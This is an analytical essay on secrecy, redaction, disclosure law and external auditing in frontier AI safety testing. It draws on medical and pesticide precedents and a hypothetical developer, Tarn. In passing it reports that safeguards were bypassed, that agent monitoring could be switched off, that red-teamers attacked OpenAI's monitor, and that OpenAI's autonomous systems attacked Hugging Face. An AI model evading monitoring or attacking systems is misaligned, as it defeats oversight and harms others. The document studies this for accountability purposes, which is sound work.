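Few classified tests of AI models are on the public record, and the public knows little about them beyond the fact that they took place. The best known are those of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Axios reported in 2024 that the agency had been testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting since April of that year. Anthropic did not release the findings. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic said that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance and that it does not publish the results.

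Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, disclosed only part of its evidence in May 2024. It reported that it had asked several models more than 600 questions on chemistry and biology, and that some of the models did about as well as people with doctoral-level training. It kept the questions private and identified the models only by colour. Readers could learn something about the state of the technology, but could not use the results to judge any company's product.

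The British institute and its American counterpart went further in November 2024, when they published a joint report on a named model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards, and described the testers' methods. It also disclosed that known methods of getting round the safeguards usually succeeded. This was not a classified test, and some findings about weapons could never appear in such detail. But it is good evidence that government testers can report a failure without showing attackers how to exploit it. Secrecy alone therefore does not explain why Tarn's readers got only one sentence.

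### The cryptography statement of December 2026

A much larger secret concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, private messages and software updates safe from eavesdroppers and forgers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models.

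The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They added that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

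American and British officials had already confirmed the main point. On 2 December, three American federal bodies, including the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, confirmed in a statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

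The British confirmation is weaker evidence than a second discovery would be. Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the finding from its American partner through classified channels. The public cannot tell whether British mathematicians then checked it themselves, which would make their agreement strong evidence, or relied on the NSA's word, like the followers of Goldman's guru.

By 6 December, outsiders had the following answers.

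| Question | What officials or the companies had said |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| When? | In "recent months"; the companies withheld the exact dates |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | Some now in use, none of them named |
| How bad are they? | No immediate threat, with no technical detail |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Whitehouse declined to answer |
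| What should people do? | Move to post-quantum cryptography faster |

The reassurances also differed in scope. The three American agencies denied that there was "an immediate and widespread threat", which leaves room for a threat that is immediate but not widespread, while the companies and Whitehouse denied any immediate threat. In a separate release for the operators of classified systems, NSA (2026) described the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, as "a significant threat". Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, took this to mean that the NSA disagreed with the government. The NSA signed both statements, and they are consistent because a threat can be significant without being immediate, though readers could understandably find them confusing.

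### Reading between the lines

A specialist could try to work out more. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) studied the advice that the NSA published on 2 December. The NSA told organisations to look out for several kinds of algorithm, including most elliptic curves, a family of methods that secure much of the web. It listed the common 256-bit curves but not RSA, the other main method, and accepted larger versions of both as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be no great threat without a machine to run it on.

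This inference is clever, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA did not describe these algorithms as broken, and that none of them was approved for national security systems. The NSA might have published much the same list if the weakness had been somewhere else. Valsorda's better clue is that the agency suddenly accepted a combined old-and-new method it had previously advised against. That suggests real haste, but it doesn't show which algorithm caused it.

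*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected conflicting remarks from other experts. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said the firm had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), a post by a well-known security writer, was later updated with a note that a reliable source had called one 256-bit curve "broken" and a warning that cryptographers use that word in their own sense. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

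Someone in Ana's position could not have used Anderson's method to choose between these experts. The people speaking freely were mostly guessing, while those who had seen the evidence were mostly silent. Soghoian understood that the latter had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke.

### Whether the secrecy was justified

The reason for withholding the method is easy to state in public. Publishing a complete attack lets everyone verify it, since, as *some notes about anthropics new results (2026)* explains, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. But if the algorithm is still protecting people's messages, attackers can use the same code to break that protection, so defenders need time to replace the algorithm first. A citizen can follow and accept that argument without any mathematics, so it does well by Thompson's standard.

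The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is less clear. Naming them would tell attackers where to look, and the companies warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. But it would also tell a hospital or a bank which systems to replace first. Capable attackers can read the NSA's advice as closely as Valsorda did, so withholding the names may have hidden more from ordinary users than from attackers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes how the silence led to speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian worried that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that could take important systems offline.

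Like Tarn's reassurance, the words "no immediate threat" are weak evidence by themselves, because officials might have used them to avoid panic and gain time even if an attack were already practical. The companies' actions are somewhat better evidence. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, starting with the critical ones. If they expected an attack within weeks, they would want to move faster if they could, and they would have little reason to make this effort if they thought the weakness was trivial.

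People could also act sensibly without knowing whether the claim was true. The move to post-quantum cryptography was already planned because of quantum computers, and Whitehouse said that people who use reputable services and automatic updates would get the protection without doing anything. With Tarn, Ana has no similar way to protect herself from a pathogen if she doubts the classified test.

In Pozen's terms, the discovery was a deep secret until 2 December and a fairly shallow one afterwards. Because the companies withheld the dates, the public cannot tell how long it was a deep secret. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA had found the same weaknesses earlier and kept them secret to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say whether it did. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security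 flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics. If he is right, officials could keep such a discovery secret without following any rule that the public has had a chance to debate.

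## Proprietary evidence and redacted reports

A government that hides a test result can at least say that it is protecting the public. Tarn blacked out the pages on training, which were not classified, mainly because a competitor could learn from them.

Developers commonly withhold a model's size, the sources of its training data, the amount of computing used to train it and the design of its filters. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the first three, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. These two reasons need separate defences. Instructions for growing a virus are dangerous whoever publishes them, regardless of Tarn's commercial interests. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publishing one would cost Tarn money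 but might benefit others.

The same page of a report can contain both commercial secrets and hazardous information. Suppose Tarn removed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data. Its method of finding them may be worth money, and the list of papers would help an attacker. Disclosing only that Tarn removed them would be neither hazardous nor worth much to a rival, and Ana would learn something about what the model knows.

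### What a redaction suggests

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove good news at no cost, buyers should treat silence as bad news. The seller with the best news discloses it, which gives the next best a reason to do the same, until only the worst are silent. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if disclosure is costly, for example because it helps competitors, some sellers with good news also stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from silent sellers with bad news.

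Suppose Ana is 90% confident that Tarn's training pages contain nothing alarming. She thinks a company would redact harmless pages 30% of the time, to protect real trade secrets, and alarming pages 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) Seeing the redaction should cut her odds from 9:1 to 3:1, which lowers her confidence to 75%. If the redactions had been made by an official who had no stake in the launch and redacted harmless and alarming pages equally often, her confidence would not have changed.

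This is why the case for secrecy is weaker when secrecy serves the party making the claim. Tarn wants people to believe its conclusion and also chooses which evidence they see. In a similar situation, American courts generally require a party that relies on its lawyer's advice as a defense to disclose that advice.

Redacting hazardous detail is less suspicious, though it can still be a bad sign. Tarn would hide a dangerous test question however the model answered it. But the model's answers are hazardous only if they are good, so if Tarn hides the answers for safety reasons, Ana can infer that the model answered dangerous questions well.

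### The case for trade secrets

The best argument for protecting trade secrets is that safety work costs money. If Tarn spends millions on a filter and has to publish the design, its rivals get the filter for nothing, and Tarn has less reason to build the next one. A rival might also copy the training method and skip the filter. Disclosure would then have helped a less careful company catch up, putting everyone, including Ana, at greater risk.

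Martinez points out in the American University Business Law Review that developers often license proprietary information from partners under non-disclosure agreements, so a law that forces disclosure could put them in breach of contract. People who expect their records to be published may also write less down, which would leave even a confidential reviewer with less to read.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide tests, the US Supreme Court held that a company's test data can be property, and that a government that promised to keep the data confidential may owe compensation for publishing them. However, the Court held that a company has no such claim if it submits data knowing that the law allows publication. A legislature can therefore require disclosure as a condition of future AI releases, as long as it gives companies advance notice.

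These arguments justify withholding methods better than they justify withholding results. A competitor gains little from learning that Tarn's filters miss one dangerous request in fifty. Tarn might lose customers by publishing that figure, but only because they would learn how well the product works.

Commercial secrecy is also the easiest kind to fix. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts it with the problem of models that recognise tests, which full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve. His example of commercial secrecy is COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American courts. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the program's proprietary method, though anyone with statistical training could have assessed it if given access. The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but required written warnings about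 its limits and barred judges from letting the score decide a sentence.

### What the law requires developers to publish

The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected California's SB 53 to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States when it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

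The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the section on redactions does not require it to send that information to anyone.

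The duty to explain redactions would give Ana something to question. If Tarn had written "trade secret: data selection method" over its blacked-out pages, she could ask why it had hidden the results as well. But the law treats a trade secret as just as good a reason for redaction as public safety, and it does not require the developer to weigh the secret against the public's interest in knowing. The developer is also the first to judge which redactions are necessary.

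A larger gap is that SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments. A developer can leave an awkward experiment out of a summary without having to explain the omission, because it hasn't redacted anything. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would cover some omissions, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

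State officials receive more information than the public does. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law.

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same redaction clause as California's law. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and lets a new state office consider further publication requirements, so New York could later require developers to publish more than summaries. That office has already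 opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require outside audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers will have to publish a copy of the audit report, redacted on the same grounds (DLA Piper, 2026).

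The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more information than it gives the public. The developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including details of the model's design and training, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

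Developers who sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They may redact these documents only if national security law requires it. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them.

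| Law | What the public receives | What officials receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A summary of training content | Technical documentation on request, and incident reports | In force and enforceable |
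| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model reports | In operation, but voluntary |

An official in Brussels may therefore know enough to meet Peter's access constraint, which requires only one well-informed citizen. Ana would learn more from the Californian documents.

### A risk report with a missing appendix

The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists item 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of the model's weights. The contents page does not show what the redacted appendix was about or whether any conclusion depends on it.

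METR, an outside group, reviewed the report's section on automated research, which concerns the danger that AI could take over research and development in some field with catastrophic results. METR saw the five passages missing from the public version, and it also lists as evidence a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". Its own confidence came partly from its own tests and from the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The hidden passages therefore did not change METR's mind about the risk or supply the missing proof.

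That is good indirect evidence that those five redactions hid nothing decisive. But it covers only one section, and a reader cannot extend it to the chapters on weapons or to the other material the company withheld.

METR had fuller access to a related Anthropic report, which dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act against its developer's intentions. It received the whole report unredacted for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. It added that its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could have observed without access to confidential material.

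Reviewers can also state whether the redacted information matters to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Ana can use that statement without knowing what was redacted, but it covers only information that METR had seen.

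The most serious failing now known in the February report was that the biological-weapons filters were off for Anthropic's contractors and the company did not know. No redaction hid this, so a reviewer who read the full, unredacted report could also have missed it.

Anthropic gave a better reason for secrecy in its next report, in August 2026. The company admitted that some use of its AI agents escaped monitoring and that there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is a safety reason that would apply equally to a company with no competitors, since a future model might learn from the details how to avoid being monitored.

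The same report also contained a redacted incident, and The Next Web lists more information about it among the things that would settle the remaining doubts. Critics can at least see the redaction and ask about it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the 186-page report, presuming that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

### The fight for the Tamiflu reports

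Medicine has a well-documented example of what hiding trial data can conceal. Governments bought large stocks of Tamiflu, an influenza drug sold by the Swiss company Roche, in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million, according to its National Audit Office. One reason for these purchases was a 2003 analysis by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, funded by Roche, which pooled ten trials and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions by 59%. Only two of the ten trials had been published in full in journals.

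In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, had relied on this analysis without seeing the unpublished trials. Cochrane's researchers asked Roche for the data. That December the company promised full study reports, but it sent only parts of them. The researchers obtained more from the European Medicines Agency, the *BMJ* campaigned for the rest, and Roche handed over the full reports in 2013.

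Tom Jefferson and colleagues published the new Cochrane review in April 2014. It analysed 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and caused more nausea and vomiting. The reviewers found no significant reduction in hospital admissions, the benefit that had mattered most to governments preparing for a pandemic.

The full reports did not end the argument. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, whose funding came indirectly from Roche, analysed patient data from the company's trials and found 63% fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza. Jefferson's team had counted everyone treated, since doctors often prescribe the drug before a test confirms the infection. By then both sides could explain why they disagreed, and a scientist outside the dispute could check their explanations. In 2017 the World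 Health Organization moved Tamiflu to a lower category on its list of essential medicines.

Regulators had seen more of the evidence all along. The American label for Tamiflu warned that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, while other officials recommended it for that purpose. That warning had not reached everyone who relied on the published summary. In October 2014 the European Medicines Agency adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports behind new medicines, and said that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential.

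### The glyphosate rulings

European judges faced a similar question about glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer, relying partly on unpublished industry studies.

Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner, had asked EFSA for two studies it used to set a safe daily intake. Four Green members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, had asked for the cancer studies. EFSA had released the raw data and findings from the cancer studies but withheld the descriptions of methods and discussion of results, saying that publishing them would harm the companies' commercial interests. The members of parliament were therefore in much the same position as Tarn's readers, who have the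 scores but not the questions.

The EU's General Court annulled both refusals on 7 March 2019. EU law normally lets an institution withhold commercially sensitive documents unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The law presumes that such an interest exists when the information relates to emissions into the environment. EFSA argued that the studies did not concern emissions, but the Court replied that farmers release glyphosate into the environment when they use it. It also held that the public has an interest in understanding how the releases could affect the environment, as well as in knowing what is released.

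Disclosure let outsiders join the scientific argument but didn't settle it. In 2021 two cancer researchers in Vienna, Armen Nersesyan and Siegfried Knasmüller, examined industry studies of whether glyphosate damages DNA and judged that most fell short of current standards. In 2023 the EU nevertheless renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years.

### How far medicines and pesticides resemble AI

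In all three fields, the company that profits from approval runs or pays for many of the tests and writes the first summary. Pesticides are the closer match to Tarn in that they reach people who never bought the product.

The law treats them differently, however. Anyone may ask the Commission for a model report that the AI Office holds, but a model's answer to a question about viruses almost certainly does not count as an emission into the environment. The requester therefore could not rely on the presumption that helped Tweedale and Hautala, and would have to show an overriding public interest in disclosure.

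Disclosure also harms an AI developer's business more than it harms a drug or pesticide company's. Patents protected Tamiflu, and Roche held the exclusive licence from the drug's inventor, Gilead Sciences, so a rival who read the trial reports still could not sell it. In the EU, rivals cannot use a pesticide company's studies to obtain approval for a set period. Tarn has no comparable protection for a training method, so the argument for trade secrets is stronger in AI than in either precedent.

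AI tests are also more dangerous to publish than drug trials, because their details could help someone build a weapon, and they go out of date sooner. More than four years passed between Roche's promise and the 2014 review, and Tamiflu was still the same chemical. Tarn would probably have replaced its model several times in that period, so access that arrives after a long campaign would come too late for Ana's decision.

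One reform that followed the glyphosate controversy avoids most of these difficulties. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application before the results are known, so that they cannot quietly drop an unfavourable one. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to register each test of dangerous abilities before running it, and could publish the number registered. If Tarn had registered ten tests and reported eight, Ana could ask what happened to the other two without seeing any of the test questions.

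## Auditors and overseers who check for the public

If Tarn registered ten tests and reported only eight, somebody would have to find out what happened to the other two. Tarn would be unlikely to let Ana into its offices, but it might let in an auditor. This is delegated verification, in which auditors, officials or representatives check evidence that the public does not see. People depend on it whenever they board an aeroplane or put money in a bank.

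In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers need similar scrutiny. They think publishing more would not be enough, because many details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They want private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, to verify developers' safety claims using deep access to non-public information.

### From the appointment to a bad finding

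AI developers have usually appointed their own auditors, so Tarn could choose a firm that it expected to be lenient.

The auditor and the developer then agree on what the auditor will see, which should include at least the finished model. Brundage and colleagues would add the model's internal workings and training, the developer's use of computing power, its records of decisions, and interviews with staff. The developer can protect its most sensitive material by showing it to only a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

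With that access, an auditor could repeat Tarn's published tests, try new ways to get around the filters, and search the logs for the two missing tests. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should choose their own measures of safety instead of just confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors in the draft but not influence the conclusions. The auditor would then publish a summary or a redacted report, and give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator.

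The consequences of a bad finding are less settled. METR published two versions of its critical review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the second of which accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found new weaknesses. The testers could tell the public about those weaknesses, but only OpenAI could decide whether to fix them.

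### What an audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence outsiders can take from them, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a system while relying heavily on the company's information | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
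| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At either of the feasible levels, a company that tried to deceive its auditor might succeed. Such an audit mainly protects Ana against Tarn's mistakes and wishful thinking. This protection is worth having, because Anthropic's contractor gap was apparently a mistake.

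An auditor could easily have missed that gap too. The biological filters were off only on the platforms that contractors used, so anyone who tested the public product would have found them working. Brundage and colleagues warn against such "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of them fails. A finding that Tarn's filters cover every user would lapse once someone switched them off for one group, if the auditor had some way to notice.

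The evaluation group Apollo Research criticises another kind of narrow scope in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the model may already have done harm inside the company. The risk also depends on the company's controls, which testers cannot judge from the model alone. Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo says tests of a final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

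### Who was checking in late 2026

After that attack became public, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions. METR's team has company equipment and office space, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessors. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can, however, require some redactions.

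OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests of whether models deceive and manipulate. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is producing findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work.

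The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

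Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a Tarn engineer informally told an auditor that the two missing tests had gone badly. Under these terms, the auditor would have to find the results or get Tarn to confirm them before publishing this. If Tarn refused, the auditor could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, so Ana would know that something was missing but not what it was.

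Governments also check models. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests them by agreement with developers. It said at the start that it was not a regulator and did not aim to declare any system safe. The institute and its US counterpart, each then called the AI Safety Institute, ran their own tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a joint exercise before Anthropic released the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

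The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is broader but also voluntary. It combines internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so the companies are due to hire auditors before they have the standards.

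| Checker | Access | Payment | Redaction | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | METR is a non-profit that raises its own funds; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | Anthropic may require some, and METR may say so | None over METR's reports |
| OpenAI's assessors | Set separately for each assessment | Transluce takes none, though OpenAI covers its computing costs | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
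| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, by agreement | Taxpayers | The institute withholds sensitive and proprietary details | Developers take part by choice |
| Auditors under the accord | Depends on each contract | The company hires the auditor | Depends on each contract | Depends on each contract |

### What an approval is worth

Ana can judge an auditor's approval the way she judged Tarn's own reassurance, by asking how often the auditor would approve an unsafe model. Suppose again that she starts out 90% confident that the model is safe, and that a strict auditor approves 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. (All the rates here are invented.) Of 1,000 models, 900 are safe, and the auditor approves 810 of them. The auditor also approves 10 of the 100 unsafe models. So 810 of the 820 approvals are correct, and an approval should raise her confidence to about 98.8%.

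A lenient auditor who approves 60% of unsafe models would approve 60 of them instead of 10, so 810 of 870 approvals, about 93.1%, would be correct. Tarn's own statement had already brought Ana's confidence to 91.4%, so a lenient audit would be worth little more than the company's word.

| Auditor | Ana's confidence after an approval | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98.8% | 50% |
| Lenient | 93.1% | 69% |
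| Equally likely to be either | 95.9% | 58% |

The last row is closest to Ana's real position, because she doesn't know how strict the auditor is. Her uncertainty makes a strict auditor's approval less useful to her, so a strict auditor has a reason to let outsiders see how it works.

Tarn could also weaken a strict audit by shopping around for auditors. If it hired three strict auditors with unrelated mistakes and published only a favourable report, about 27 of the 100 unsafe models would get an approval instead of 10. Ana's confidence should then be about 97.1%, or lower if she suspects that Tarn would have hired a fourth auditor had the first three rejected the model. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

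Even the strict auditor's approval does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. After approval, the odds that the system is safe are 81 to 1, which is too low if a mistaken release would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay.

### When the audited company pays

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator before METR moved into Anthropic's offices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither source existed yet.

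Financial audit gives good reason to worry about such arrangements. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year, after it emerged that its accounts had hidden huge debts. Andersen had more than one reason to keep Enron happy, and its fees do not prove why it approved the accounts. But Congress took the conflict of interest seriously enough to ban auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, though it left companies paying for their own audits.

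The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others might repeat their measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

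The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. It also relied on a second team measuring the same chimney, and an expert's judgement about a model is harder to recheck. Still, a regulator could copy most of the design. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, the regulator could assign auditors at random, and another team could repeat a sample of their tests. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and developers.

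Taking no money doesn't make an auditor fully independent. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. They plan to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to avoid annoying OpenAI, even though OpenAI isn't paying it. Its best protection is a promise to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Ana could then see whether the refusals all concerned the same subject.

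### Auditors who know the people they audit

An auditor can also become too close to a company without being paid by it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many of these ties would disqualify an accountant. He adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

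METR's published work counts against the charge that it simply approves what its friends do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It had also criticised the February report. But METR has never concluded that the risk was high and Anthropic should stop. Friendships and the threat of losing access would matter most in such a case, so the record so far is only moderately reassuring.

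The August report also shows what someone with inside access can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of about 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was not false, but it sounded more definite than the private one, much as the British dossier on Iraq did. This time, someone outside the company had read both versions and could point out the difference.

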